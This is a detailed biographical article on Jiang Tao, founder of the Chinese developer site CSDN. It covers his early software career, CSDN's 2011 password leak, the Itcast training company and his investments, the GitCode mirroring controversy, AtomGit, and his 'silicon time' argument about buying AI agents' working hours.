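# Jiang Tao, founder of the Chinese developer community CSDN

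## From programmer to founder of CSDN, 1987 to 2011

Jiang Tao (蒋涛) is a Chinese programmer and entrepreneur who founded the Chinese Software Developer Network, or CSDN, in 1999 and still chairs it. CSDN is a website where programmers ask each other technical questions, keep blogs, read industry news and look for work. According to *CSDN创始人蒋涛：时间第一次可以被采购， 开发者的红利在硅基时间里* (2026), an article publicising CSDN's October 2026 programmers' conference in Changsha, Jiang also chairs the Singularity Intelligence Research Institute and sits on the council of the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese non-profit that supports open-source software.

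Jiang matters to Chinese developers mainly because of CSDN. In 2011 a report by the state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Web security questioned after data leak*, called CSDN the country's largest website for programmers. *Who we are*, CSDN's page for foreign companies that want to reach Chinese programmers, describes the company as "Stack Overflow + GitHub for Chinese developers". Stack Overflow is an American question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub is an American site where they store code and work on it together. The comparison to GitHub applies only to CSDN's later history, because in its first decade CSDN was a forum, to which it then added blogs.

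### University and desktop software

Most of the information about Jiang's early career comes from short biographies, which he or his companies probably supplied. China Daily's *Jiang Tao* (2012) gives the most dates. It lists him as a student at Sichuan University from 1987 to 1991, majoring in computational mathematics and application software. Computational mathematics is the study of how to solve equations numerically on a computer, including how fast and how accurate different methods are.

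According to the same profile, Jiang managed Chinese application development at Giant Group from 1992 to 1995 and took charge of its handwriting computer. Giant was a computer company, although China Daily describes it as an educational institute. A handwriting computer accepts pen strokes instead of typing, and its software has to identify which of several thousand characters the user has written. This appealed to users in China because a keyboard can't fit a key for every character, so typing Chinese requires learning a scheme for entering characters by sound or shape.

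Jiang then went to Kingsoft, a Beijing software company, where he was vice president for technical product development in 1997. PowerWord (Ciba in Chinese), an electronic dictionary that let Chinese readers look up English words on their own computers, was the product that lasted. Latka's *Jiang Tao*, a biography on a site that collects data about software companies, calls it the most popular desktop software in China but gives no date or sales figure. China Daily credits Jiang's leadership with two more Kingsoft programs, WordEasy and one it translates as "Chivalric", which is probably the company's martial-arts role-playing game.

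The date on which Jiang left Giant is slightly uncertain. China Daily gives 1995, while the other source, a US stock market filing, gives only a single span, 1992 to 1997, for his time at Giant and Kingsoft together. The two accounts are compatible if he changed companies during that span. The filing, TradeUP Global's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), includes his biography because he was due to become an independent director of TradeUP Global, a shell company that planned to raise money from investors and then merge with an operating business. It is also imprecise about chronology, since it lists a product from his next company among his work at Giant and Kingsoft.

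Jiang co-founded his next company, Herosoft, in Beijing in 1998. As general manager, he launched Super Player 5.0, a video player for personal computers. Many Chinese households then watched films on video CDs, a cheap disc format that came before the DVD, and a software player let them watch these discs on an ordinary PC. How much of the player was Jiang's own work is unclear. TradeUP Global credits him with leading its development, and Latka calls him Herosoft's founder and chief executive without mentioning partners. But the version number 5.0 in the company's first year suggests that somebody had already written earlier versions. Jiang's share of the programming on the other products is also unclear. Every biography presents him as the manager in charge, and none separates the code he wrote from the code his teams wrote.

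### Starting CSDN

Jiang founded CSDN within about a year of Herosoft. TradeUP Global dates the founding to January 1999, while reference entries on the site have given its launch as March 1999. The difference may only reflect the time between starting the project and opening the website.

CSDN launched before June 2004, the date some entries give. PalmSource, which made the operating system for Palm's handheld computers, announced a developer forum with CSDN in December 2003, and China Daily reports that Jiang established the site in 1999. Somebody may have mistaken a reopening for the launch. The forums apparently closed for two weeks in June 2004, probably for political reasons, since CSDN afterwards blocked posts containing the names of political leaders and organisations.

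Jiang's reasons for starting the site are much harder to establish. In a January 2019 speech to a software industry meeting, published by Huanqiu as *CSDN 创始人蒋涛:AI 定义的开发者时代* (2019), he covered the founding in one sentence, saying that "we" had built a community for Chinese software developers in the era of the PC internet and had served developers ever since. He named no colleagues and described no particular moment or grievance. China Daily writes of his devotion to an open platform for sharing among technical people, but profiles often describe founders this way, and this one appeared thirteen years after the founding. One guess, based on his career, is that he had spent most of the 1990s managing programmers and knew how often they got stuck.

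It is equally unclear who paid for CSDN's servers in 1999. Jiang may have used his own savings, money from Herosoft or an investor's money, but the public biographies don't show which. In the 2019 speech he listed the services that CSDN had built around its members, including a magazine, book publishing, recruitment and training. These could plausibly have funded the free forum later, but they started after it did. Programmer magazine dates from 2000 and the training business from 2005.

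### Points for answers

How the forum worked is better documented than how it began. A member posted a problem on the board for its subject and offered CSDN points for help. Other members replied underneath, and the member who had asked awarded the points to whoever had helped. On the busier boards, a reply could arrive within a few hours, sometimes within minutes. Most replies were just long enough to point out the mistake and suggest a fix, though some included code and ran to several pages. From 2002, some of Microsoft's technical support staff also answered questions there.

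The points were not money, but members could see from the number offered how badly someone wanted an answer. Awarding them was a public thank-you on a site that also ranked its members. The person asking had to judge the answers without already knowing the solution. This is less of a problem for programming questions than for other kinds, because the asker can paste in the suggested code and see whether the program runs.

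A 2007 thread on Kanxue, another Chinese programming forum, gives an idea of what happened when volunteers had no reason to keep answering strangers. *[建议]要把声望机制落到实处* (2007) opens with a complaint that Kanxue had a reputation system but did not really use it, so helpful members got nothing and many requests for help went unanswered. Another member agreed, saying that he had replied to plenty of posts without any sign of thanks from the people he helped, and could no longer be bothered. A third proposed a points system like CSDN's. This short exchange is little evidence of how well CSDN's points worked in practice, but it suggests that by 2007 programmers elsewhere knew the system well enough to propose copying it in half a line.

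### The password leak of December 2011

On 21 December 2011 a file with the details of more than six million CSDN accounts appeared online, free for anyone to download. Qihoo 360, a Beijing antivirus company, drew attention to it first. The file held user names, email addresses and passwords, all in plain text. Have I Been Pwned's *China Software Developer Network Data Breach* (2025), an entry in a service that lets people check whether their details have leaked, puts the number of accounts at 6.4 million.

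The passwords were readable because CSDN had stored them in plain text, exactly as members had typed them. A website can instead run each password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards and impractical to reverse, and keep only the result. When the member next logs in, the site repeats the calculation on the password entered and compares the two results. A thief who copies the database still has to guess the passwords behind the results. Sites can make the guessing harder by mixing a different random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing it. Mirante and Cappos (2013), in a study of password leaks, explain that an attacker has to work on salted hashes one at a time instead of as a group. Good practice, in their summary, also includes choosing a hash function designed for passwords and running it for many rounds, so that each guess takes longer.

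The passwords were in plain text, so anyone with the file could read them. Yang, Hung and Lin (2012), in *Loose Password Security in Chinese Cyber World*, studied more than 60 million records from the Chinese sites whose data leaked that week. They found that people commonly used the same password for several accounts, and that passwords often contained ordinary words, birthdays or the names of relatives. So a CSDN password could well open the same person's email or payment account. One office worker in Beijing told Xinhua that changing all her passwords had taken almost an hour.

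The CSDN leak was the first of many. According to China Trade News (2012), the national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC, had counted 26 suspected leaked databases by 29 December, with a total of 278 million account and password entries. A CNCERT/CC official had already warned that some of the claims could be false or exaggerated.

CSDN apologised to its users in an open letter. According to gzipped_tar's summary on the technology site Slashdot, *Chinese Developer Forum Leaks 6 Million User Credentials*, CSDN had stored passwords created before April 2009 in plain text and encrypted later ones. CNCERT/CC gave the same date and said it had found no similar problem in the newer database. Neither account specifies what "encrypted" meant, which could be anything from a weak, unsalted hash to a strong one. CSDN also said that the file was a backup from 2009, that it did not yet know how the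 file had got out, and that it had gone to the police. The apology came from the company, and no statement by Jiang himself about the leak is on record. Xinhua's report on the leak quoted officials, a Qihoo 360 expert and an angry user, but not Jiang.

The police findings do not fit CSDN's account very well. Shine's *Hacker held for leaking info on 6 million netizens*, which relays a Beijing News story, reports that the police concluded most of the leaked data dated from July 2009 to July 2010, so somebody had broken into the server before July 2010. A backup from 2009 would not contain records from 2010. And if CSDN encrypted every new password from April 2009, a file of mostly later data should not have been full of readable passwords. Part of the conflict may be a matter of wording. CSDN's explanation depended on when a member had created a password, so old plain-text passwords could have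 stayed in the database long after the switch to encryption, and the police may have been going by the date of later activity on the account. CSDN's letter also warned that people who had joined between September 2010 and January 2011 might have had their email addresses exposed, so the company itself allowed for the loss of data newer than any 2009 backup.

Two suspects were in custody by the middle of January 2012. On 4 February, police caught a man surnamed Zeng in Wenzhou, Zhejiang province, and detained him on charges of illegally acquiring computer data. The Hacker News (2012) reported the arrest in March. Zeng admitted getting into the CSDN server in April 2010 through a flaw in the system. If the leaked records run to July 2010, he or someone else must have copied data again after that first entry.

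Zeng had drawn the attention of the police with a post he put online in September 2010, fifteen months before the file appeared, in which he claimed to control CSDN's database and offered to cooperate with the site. It is not known whether anyone at CSDN saw the post. In December 2011, CNCERT/CC had ordered the company to repair its systems and help its users secure their accounts. Neither Shine nor The Hacker News reported any penalty on CSDN itself, so it is unclear whether the authorities imposed one.

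## Magazine, books, training and venture investment

The forum was free, so CSDN had to earn its money elsewhere, including from its magazine, books, recruitment service and training. Readers buy books, students pay for courses, and employers usually pay a recruitment site for access to candidates. A magazine can charge both readers and advertisers. CSDN also sells access to its members directly, which is the purpose of its page for foreign companies. Jiang gave no revenue figures for these businesses in his 2019 speech, so it is unclear which of them kept the website going.

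The size of CSDN's audience is also uncertain. In the speech published by Huanqiu, Jiang said CSDN had more than 60 million registered accounts, but only 27 million users after the company removed duplicates. He compared this with GitHub's 31 million registered members and concluded that CSDN was the world's second-largest developer community. Neither CSDN figure shows how many people still used the site, which would matter more to an advertiser. Two years later, *TradeUP 88 Corp* (Sozzi, 2021), a page about a US shell company, included a biography of Jiang that credited CSDN with more than 31 million registered users and "90% of Chinese developers". It doesn't explain how the 90% was calculated.

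### Programmer magazine and Broadview

Jiang started Programmer magazine (《程序员》) in 2000, a year after the website. Unlike the forum, it could offer longer articles chosen by an editor. China Daily introduced him in 2012 as founder and chairman of "CSDN and Programmer magazine", which suggests the magazine was still an important part of his public role. CSDN later revived it as New Programmer (《新程序员》). Jiang's biographies don't name the magazine's editors, describe an issue or explain why the original magazine ended.

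Broadview, the technical publisher that Jiang co-founded in 2003, gets a single line in the same profile, with no partners, titles or sales.

### Itcast

Itcast, a company that trains programmers, is far better documented because it later sold shares to the public. China Daily dates its founding to 2005 and calls Jiang a co-founder. The company, 传智教育, dates the start of its Beijing predecessor to 8 May 2006 in its *2022 年年度社会责任报告* (2023). The founders may have started work before they registered the business.

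Itcast became the listed company Jiangsu Chuanzhiboke (传智播客) Education Technology. Its listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票上市公告书* (2021), gives itcast.cn as the company's website. The shares began trading in Shenzhen on 12 January 2021 under the short name 传智教育 (Chuanzhi Education).

Although Jiang had made his name with a website, Itcast, the training company he co-founded, earned most of its revenue from courses taught by teachers in rented classrooms. *传智播客（839976）* (邱, 2018), a research note on the company, lists courses in Java, Python, cloud computing and the design of web pages and phone apps, taught in 16 cities by mid-2017. Revenue rose from 197 million yuan in 2015 to 537 million in 2016, when net profit was 101 million. (The note's text has 527 million for 2016, but its regional breakdown and growth rate both give 537 million.) Online courses brought in only 0.27% of revenue in 2016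 and 2.59% in the first half of 2019.

CSDN's members probably did not make up most of Itcast's students, at least by 2016. More than 70% of the students came on the recommendation of earlier ones, according to company figures that 邱 cites. Itcast spent 10% of its revenue on selling, while its larger rival Tarena spent 33%. CSDN could have mattered more in the early years, when Itcast had few former students to recommend it, but there are no figures for that period.

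The two companies sometimes worked together. 中国电子学会's *2014年全国高校IT骨干教师暑期培训班实施方案* (2014), the plan for a summer course for university computing teachers, lists Itcast as running the course and CSDN's operating company as one of several supporting organisations. Each teacher, or perhaps the teacher's university, paid 4,980 yuan for twelve days of classes, excluding food and lodging.

Itcast also ran a college in Shuyang, Jiangsu province, with courses lasting two and a half to four years. Students could pay at the start of each term, or pay nothing until they finished and then pay 10,000 to 30,000 yuan more. Those who met the conditions of a job guarantee could apply to have the fees waived. The second option was in effect a loan from Itcast, which carried some of the risk that students wouldn't find work. The college was a small part of the business. Short courses for adults brought in 95%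 of revenue, according to the broker's report *产品型”IT 培训领军，扩张与延展可期* (2021), which put 2019 revenue at 924 million yuan and net profit at 180 million.

By 2026 the company had shifted its training towards AI. In July, investors asked its managers whether AI would replace programmers and so reduce demand for training. The managers replied that AI would redefine the job instead, according to 传智教育's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), the company's record of the meeting. They conceded that jobs consisting purely of writing code were shrinking as a share of vacancies, but expected demand for AI training to keep growing. The company sells training, so it has an obvious interest in this answer. But most of the students in its in-person job courses were already studying either AI applications and agents or the development of large AI models, according to its record of a meeting the following month, 传智教育's *投资者关系活动记录表*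 (2026).

### Jiang's stake in Itcast

Zonebourse's *Tao Jiang*, an entry on a financial data site, lists a man of that name as a former director of Chuanzhiboke (Itcast) who held 12.9 million of its shares in January 2023. The entry does not mention CSDN, and the name alone is weak evidence that he is CSDN's founder, because Itcast had two people whose names are written Jiang Tao in the Latin alphabet. One was 蒋涛, a major shareholder whose name has the same characters as the founder's. The other was 姜涛, who ran Java teaching in Shenzhen and owned at most about 240,000 shares through a staff partnership, so the holding that Zonebourse lists can't be his.

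The major shareholder is almost certainly the founder of CSDN. Their names are written with the same characters, China Daily lists Itcast among the companies that CSDN's founder co-founded, and his biography in Sozzi names it among his investments. There is also a financial link through Chen Qiong, one of Itcast's two controlling shareholders, who owned 2.37% of a Suzhou investment partnership whose name contains 极客帮, the Chinese name of Jiang's venture fund GeekFounders.

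Jiang's role as an Itcast shareholder is clearest in *关于江苏传智播客教育科技股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并上市的补充法律意见（三）* (2020), a legal opinion that the company's lawyers, 北京市天元律师事务所, wrote for the securities regulator. In 2015 Jiang, Chen and Li Huoming, who later became chairman, transferred some of their shares to two senior managers as an incentive. In March 2016 Jiang moved his own shares into a partnership called Tianjin Xinyiyun, which several Itcast managers later joined.

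The Xinyiyun partnership then sold about 70% of its Itcast shares, at prices that imply total proceeds of roughly 260 to 300 million yuan. Its stake fell from 21.79% in September 2017 to 5.99% immediately after the stock market listing, partly because Itcast issued new shares to the public. The 70% figure adjusts for that and for an earlier issue of bonus shares. The lawyers attribute the sales to the partners' own need for funds but don't break down the proceeds by partner, so Jiang's share is unknown.

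Some of this money came with a condition attached. In September 2017 Itcast also issued new shares to outside investors, at a price that valued the whole company at about 2 billion yuan. The buyers included a fund of Sinovation Ventures, the investment firm of the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee. Jiang, Li and Chen promised to buy these shares back if things went badly, and Jiang made similar promises to investors who bought existing shares from Xinyiyun. The investors could demand their money back if, for example:

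- they had not been able to sell their shares by 31 December 2020, and the two sides had not agreed on another way out;
- profit, leaving out one-off items, grew by less than 15% a year on average over 2017, 2018 and 2019;
- profit on the same measure fell in any one of those years.

The buyback price was the original investment plus simple interest of 8% a year, minus any dividends the investor had received. An investor who had put in 10 million yuan and received no dividends could have asked for 12.4 million after three years. Jiang therefore still carried some risk on the shares he sold, since a bad year at Itcast could have forced him to buy some back for more than he got for them.

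Itcast may have only narrowly met or missed the growth target. According to the 2021 broker's report, its net profit grew 15.0% a year between 2017 and 2019, but this figure uses a different measure of profit and excludes the growth in 2017 itself. In any case, the parties agreed in April 2019 that the promises would lapse once Itcast signed its prospectus and come back into force if the listing failed. The listing went ahead. Itcast took online applications for its shares on 31 December 2020, the date of the original deadline, and priced them at 8.46 yuan, according to 传智教育's *首次公开发行股票网上申购情况及中签率公告* (2021).

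At that price, the 12.9 million shares that Zonebourse attributes to Jiang would have been worth about 109 million yuan. Zonebourse valued them at 18 million US dollars in April 2024. Its figure of 4.71% for his stake looks wrong, because 12.9 million shares were about 3.2% of the total at the time of the listing. It gives no dates for his time as a director, but he was not on the board that took office in June 2019.

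Jiang also sold an internet domain name to Itcast's Beijing subsidiary that year for 123,063 yuan, according to 北京市天元律师事务所's *关于江苏传智播客教育科技股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并上市的补充法律意见（四）* (2020). The lawyers considered the price in line with the market.

### GeekFounders and the shell companies

GeekFounders is Jiang's venture fund. Its Chinese name, 极客帮, sounds the same as 极客邦, the name of an unrelated media company for programmers. According to the fund's own description, reproduced in Munich Startup's *GeekFounders*, a group of chief executives who were still running their own start-ups created it to back technical founders building mobile internet businesses.

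The biography in Sozzi gives two dates for the fund. It lists Jiang as founding partner "from June 2014" and then says he founded GeekFounders in June 2011. Embarc's *TradeUP Acquisition Corp*, a page on another shell company, also gives 2011. The dates may differ because Jiang began investing his own money in 2011 and raised a formal fund with partners in 2014. Both pages call him an angel investor, someone who invests in companies at a very early stage, often before they have much revenue.

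Sozzi names five companies in which Jiang led investments through GeekFounders:

- Juhe, which supplies data to other companies' software;
- SequoiaDB, which makes database software;
- Locojoy, the developer of the mobile game "I'm MT";
- ITJuzi, which tracks start-ups and their funding;
- Itcast.

The biography's list probably mixes Jiang's personal holdings with the fund's. Jiang co-founded Itcast at least five years before the earlier date for GeekFounders, and he held his shares first in his own name and then through Xinyiyun. 北京市天元律师事务所 lists no fund under the GeekFounders name among Itcast's shareholders before the listing. Some of the other four entries could be personal investments too.

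This makes it hard to judge GeekFounders as an investor. Itcast is the only one of the five with a well-documented outcome, and the fund can't really take credit for its success. Jiang's biographies don't give the size of the fund, what it paid for its stakes or what it earned from them.

In 2021, Jiang joined the boards of two US-listed shell companies, TradeUP Global and TradeUP Acquisition. TradeUP Global set out to raise $40 million. TradeUP Acquisition raised the same amount that July and merged with Estrella Biopharma two years later, according to Embarc.

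## Code hosting and open-source roles, 2019 to 2026

When CSDN launched a code hosting platform in 2023, its main advantage was that it could advertise the platform to its tens of millions of registered users. Developers have little reason to join a new hosting site until others keep projects there.

### Counting CSDN's members

Based on the figures Jiang gave in January 2019, the average CSDN member had at least 2.2 accounts. He didn't explain how the company identified duplicate accounts, but it could have matched phone numbers or email addresses.

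Even without the duplicates, his count of 27 million users included everyone who had registered in the previous twenty years. A student who signed up in 2003 to ask one question counted the same as a daily visitor. A count of active users, the people who use a site within a set period such as a month, would leave the student out.

Later totals probably continue the count of 27 million. GitCode's *About Us* gives CSDN 52 million users. That is fewer than the accounts CSDN already had in 2019, so it presumably excludes duplicates. The total implies growth of about 3.6 million users a year since the end of 2018, slightly faster than the 3 million or more that Huanqiu's transcript of the 2019 speech gives for 2018 alone. The article publicising the October 2026 conference in Changsha mentions 54 million developers. It doesn't explicitly call them CSDN members, but the figure is so close to 52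 million that it probably comes from the company's own count.

Most of CSDN's 27 million users in 2019 can't have been working programmers. Sun Wenlong (2023), in *为开发者服务 让梦想成为现实*, cites an estimate by the research firm Evans Data that there were 26.9 million software developers worldwide in 2022, slightly fewer than CSDN's users three years earlier. The membership must include a great many students, hobbyists and people who have left the field. Sun's article also shows how loosely people use the word "developer". It says China has more than 9 million open-source developers and ranks fourth in the world. The top four countries would then have at least 36 million between them, well above the Evans Data total for all developers.

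Jiang used the right figure for GitHub when he ranked CSDN second in the world. TechPowerUp, a technology news site, also wrote that GitHub reported around 31 million developers. But the ranking counts only registrations, so it leaves out people who read a site without joining. It also treats a site where people mostly read articles and ask questions as equivalent to one where they store code.

GitHub has also grown much faster than CSDN since 2019. It had nearly 200 million developers by the end of 2025, according to CNR (2026), the website of China National Radio. CSDN's membership was almost nine tenths of GitHub's in 2019 and is now about a quarter. CSDN's main Chinese rival in code hosting was Gitee. TechPowerUp reported that Gitee had 5 million developers, and CNR later put the number at more than 20 million.

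### GitCode and the copied projects

CSDN and Huawei Cloud launched GitCode on 22 September 2023. A separate company, Chongqing Open Source Co-creation Technology, operates it. CSDN contributed its audience, and Huawei contributed its CodeArts programming tools. The platform also relies on other Huawei technology, including its database software. GitCode stores AI models and datasets as well as code, and offers computing power for training and running models.

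China already had a reason to want its own hosting platforms, because Microsoft-owned GitHub had cut off users in places under US sanctions, including Iran, Syria and Crimea. TechPowerUp presented Chinese support for Gitee as a response to the risk of a similar cutoff. GitCode says its own service is needed because GitHub is slow to reach from China. It keeps copies of more than 2 million GitHub projects and updates them around the clock, which it calls "acceleration". It says the copies include every open-source project with a high number of stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

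Such a copy is usually called a mirror. GitHub and GitCode both use Git, a program that records every change to a project along with the name and email address of whoever made it. Anyone can download a public project with its complete history. To mirror one, a platform downloads the project and its history once, then checks the original at intervals and fetches only the new changes. The mirror includes the authors' names because they are part of the history. GitHub keeps bug reports (called issues) and the discussions around proposed changes (called pull requests) in its own database, outside Git, so a platform that wants them has to collect them separately. The platform also has to decide whose account to show as the owner of the copy, and GitCode got into trouble over this decision.

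On 26 June 2024, Landian News reported in *CSDN's subsidiary, GitCode, is currently engaged in the mass migration* that GitCode was copying GitHub projects in bulk and automatically creating profile pages for their developers without asking them. The developers had no control over these pages. One developer, ssp97, published a statement on GitHub after friends pointed out the copies. GitCode had mirrored several active projects, including issues and pull requests, under the same username. ssp97 called this an unauthorised use of their name, denied any connection with the GitCode page and refused to answer questions or complaints from the page's users.

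That refusal points to a practical problem with the copies. Someone who finds a project on GitCode may report a bug there and wait for a reply from a person who doesn't know the page exists. Other developers complained that the copies weren't clearly labeled, and that they needed a Chinese phone number to open the account required to claim a page.

Landian News also accused CSDN of replacing GitHub links with GitCode links in CSDN's articles and in the introductory "README" files of the copied projects. Landian thought the purpose was to win search traffic. CSDN's articles rank high on Google and Baidu, and search engines tend to favour pages that prominent sites link to, so the new links would push GitCode up the results. This motive is plausible, and faster downloads don't explain rewriting links in old articles. It is less clear how GitCode changed the links in the README files. Editing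 the stored files would have given each copy a different history from its original and made updates harder, so GitCode may have swapped the links only when it displayed the page.

Developers often copy projects, usually their own, from one platform to another. *An Exploratory Study to Find Motives Behind Cross-platform Forks* (2020) examined a random sample of 100 likely cross-platform copies and found that almost 70% existed only so that a developer could have the project in an account on another site. GitCode's copies were unusual because the platform made millions of them itself and put other people's names on them.

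Several people replied in online discussions at the time that open-source licences allow copying, which is correct for most of the code. A typical licence lets anyone copy and redistribute a project, even for profit, if they keep the copyright notice and licence text. A developer who chooses such a licence can't object to a Chinese company making a copy.

But the licence doesn't cover everything GitCode copied. It gives permission to use the code, but not for a stranger to open an account in the author's name. The common three-clause BSD licence forbids using contributors' names to promote a product based on their code without their permission. People who comment in issues and pull requests haven't necessarily put their words under the project's licence. Plenty of public projects on GitHub have no licence. GitHub's terms let other users view these and copy them within GitHub, but republishing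 them elsewhere requires the author's permission. GitCode describes its 2 million copies as open-source projects but gives no breakdown by licence, so it is hard to know how many had none.

Neither GitCode nor Jiang appears to have answered the complaints in public, and the platform still advertises the mirrors as one of its main advantages. Clearly labeling each copy and leaving the developer's username off its page would have met most of the objections while still giving users in China faster downloads.

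### The OpenAtom Foundation and AtomGit

While building GitCode with Huawei, CSDN was also helping to build a second hosting platform, for the OpenAtom Foundation (开放原子开源基金会), a non-profit on whose council Jiang sits. The foundation was established in June 2020, and Sun, who chaired it in 2023, calls it the first open-source foundation in China. Such foundations host projects outside any one company, which makes it easier for competitors to work on the same code. OpenAtom gives its projects legal advice on licences and trademarks and helps publicise them. Its review committee, which decides which projects to admit, had approved 45 by December 2023 and has now approved more than 70. The foundation's donors include Alibaba, Huawei and Intel.

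OpenAtom is also part of Chinese industrial policy. Cheung (2024), in *Open-Source Technology and PRC National Strategy*, describes its work as part of a strategy to get around American restrictions on technology. Its two flagship projects came from Huawei: OpenHarmony, the open-source version of Huawei's operating system for phones and other devices, and openEuler, a version of Linux. According to the newsletter chinapolicy, openEuler accounted for 57.3% of newly installed server operating systems in China in 2025, up from 50.2% a year earlier. The same newsletter describes a policy of replacing foreign tools where a good Chinese substitute exists and building a backup where one doesn't. A Chinese copy of GitHub's most popular projects would fit that policy, although there is no evidence that anyone in government asked GitCode to make one.

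AtomGit is the foundation's own hosting platform. Sun writes that OpenAtom developed it with Alibaba and CSDN, using state funds, and he presents it as a neutral place to keep code. His article marked the release of a version with code review and community features in December 2023, less than three months after GitCode opened. CSDN worked on both platforms, which had similar functions, partnering with Huawei on GitCode and Alibaba on AtomGit. Sun doesn't explain how the partners divided the work or whether CSDN received any of the state money.

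The two platforms began to merge on 28 October 2025. Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025) reports that OpenAtom presented a new AtomGit that day, built with Alibaba Cloud, CSDN, Beihang University and a research institute of the state-owned electronics group CETC. It would combine code with AI models, datasets and computing power, and support Chinese-made AI chips. The finished platform was due to launch on 21 November. GitCode told its users they could use one account on both sites and move their data between them.

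Jiang announced that AtomGit aimed to have ten times as many developers and forty times as many AI models within three years. It started with 1.6 million developers, so its target was 16 million by late 2028. To meet both targets, the number of developers would have to more than double each year, and the number of models would have to grow about 3.4-fold each year. Pandaily doesn't give the starting number of models, so the target number can't be calculated.

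Jiang's targets, at least as Pandaily reports them, don't define "developer". The developer target is ambitious if it means people who keep code on AtomGit, but much easier to meet if it means accounts. The 1.6 million developers were equal to about 3% of CSDN's 52 million users, and AtomGit could reach 16 million if fewer than a third of CSDN's users opened an account, even if they never stored code there.

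At a government press conference on 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, head of the science and technology department at China's industry ministry, mentioned AtomGit while listing the achievements of a campaign to bring AI into manufacturing, but gave no figures for the platform. *国新办新闻发布会｜工信部提及AtomGit* (2026), a promotional article, celebrates the mention at length. It also reports that more than ten robotics projects had joined G-Star, a programme that promotes selected open-source projects. The official website of one of them, OpenLoong, links to code on AtomGit for controlling humanoid robots.

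G-Star started as a GitCode programme, so its appearance under AtomGit's name is a sign that the merger was going ahead. The merger was probably still incomplete in the summer, when ITBear's *我国开源生态版图再扩容，AI与具身智能领航，开发者规模全球前列* (2026) listed AtomGit and GitCode as separate platforms. AtomGit needed roughly 3.4 million developers by the end of October 2026 to be on course for its target. The promotional article gives no total for developers or models, which is a little surprising, since a good number would have been worth publicising.

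### Jiang's posts and conferences

Jiang announced the AtomGit targets as a representative of OpenAtom. His Chinese title there is 理事, an ordinary member of the council that oversees the foundation. Pandaily calls him "Director of the OpenAtom Foundation", which is accurate only in the sense of a member of a board of directors and could be misread as meaning that he runs the foundation. The head of the council is the 理事长, a title Sun held in 2023. Jiang holds the title of 理事长 at the Singularity Intelligence Research Institute (奇点智能研究院).

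Jiang helps to oversee the OpenAtom foundation, which promotes AtomGit as neutral, and he chairs CSDN, which helped to build AtomGit and whose own platform is merging into it. Open-source foundations often give council seats to people from the companies that support them, but his position at CSDN gives him a commercial interest in AtomGit's success when he speaks for the foundation.

CSDN also runs conferences, and Jiang's role is clearest in the one for Programmers' Day. Chinese programmers celebrate on 24 October because the date, written 10/24, matches 1,024, a round number in computing because it is a power of two. The 2026 event took place in Changsha on 24 and 25 October. *CSDN创始人蒋涛：时间第一次可以被采购， 开发者的红利在硅基时间里* names the main organiser as Changsha Developer Technology, which ssp97's statement identifies as the parent of CSDN's operator. Jiang gave the first keynote speech and taught a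 class for business executives the next day. CSDN also launched DevOrder at the event, a marketplace where companies can commission work from AI developers.

GOSIM is a series of international conferences on open-source software and AI. CSDN ran the Shenzhen conference on 16 and 17 October 2026, according to PR Newswire's *210+开源与AI大咖共话Agent、大模型与机器人，GOSIM Shenzhen 2026圆满收官！* (2026), a press release whose title mentions more than 210 experts. CSDN also had at least an administrative role in the 2025 conference in Hangzhou, since the ticket page listed a CSDN email address for invoice requests. Jiang's own role at either event is unclear.

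Jiang's part in the open-source forum held in Beijing on 25 June 2026 is also unclear. The forum was the 21st in a series connected with COPU, an alliance that promotes open-source software in China. PR Newswire's *第 21 届开源中国•开源世界高峰论坛圆满收官！* (2026) includes CSDN among its keywords, alongside Huawei, ZTE and Xiaomi. CSDN may have helped to organise the forum, sent a speaker or only publicised it.

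## What Jiang says about AI and programmers

Jiang's main argument about AI is that companies can now buy working time that used to come only from people, because AI agents can carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. He calls this "silicon time" (硅基时间). He made the argument in both of his talks at the Changsha conference in October 2026. In his January 2019 speech, he had still called AI weak.

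Huanqiu's transcript gives the 2019 speech in Jiang's own words. The main account of the Changsha talks, *CSDN创始人蒋涛：时间第一次可以被采购， 开发者的红利在硅基时间里*, is a promotional article that doesn't always separate Jiang's words from the writer's. Most of the article's figures come from CSDN or have no stated source.

### The 2019 speech

In 2019 Jiang said that anyone who used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could tell that AI was still very dim, although it was improving fast. He believed that a new technology changes industries only after developers start to study and discuss it, so he looked for evidence of AI's spread in CSDN blog posts about machine learning, deep learning and TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. The number of posts roughly tripled around 2012 and 2013. In 2016 the number of people writing about deep learning rose from 2,208 to 6,329. Jiang attributed much of this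 increase to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year.

This measure was crude, since it didn't adjust for CSDN's growth and counted a beginner's notes the same as an expert's, but it identified the right technology. The same test made Jiang sceptical about the internet of things, because no company's system had won general support among developers. He then included the internet of things anyway, along with blockchain, in a list of five technologies that would change the world.

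In 2019, Jiang predicted that AI might destroy jobs, "but AI will also create more work", as he said every technological revolution had shown. The Chinese phrase can mean simply that new jobs will appear. He never compared the gains with the losses, so the transcript doesn't show that he expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

His example was Go, where professional players were now learning from an open program that a Belgian programmer had written using DeepMind's published research and volunteers had helped to train. Jiang advised doing the same in other fields and using AI to advance one's own career. At the 2024 Changsha conference, he showed programmers AI writing code on stage from instructions in ordinary language, according to 虎嗅网's *今年的1024，可能是最后一个程序员节* (2026).

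### Buying time

Jiang's 2026 argument starts from the old assumption that a company's output equals the number of its workers times the hours they work. A person does one task at a time, gets tired and, by his estimate, costs about 125 yuan an hour. Agents can work on many tasks at once, day and night, for 1 to 10 yuan an hour. A company that wants more work done can therefore buy more tokens, the units of text in which AI providers charge, instead of hiring. He replaces the old assumption with a formula:

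output = human time + (silicon time × parallel coefficient)

The parallel coefficient is the number of "effective" tasks that the agents are working on at the same time.

For example, suppose a programmer works for 8 hours while agents spend 8 hours on each of 5 tasks. Output is 8 + (8 × 5) = 48 hours of work. If the agents sit idle for 80% of that time, they work 1.6 hours on each task, and output falls to 8 + (1.6 × 5) = 16 hours. That is twice what the programmer would produce alone, but a third of the first result.

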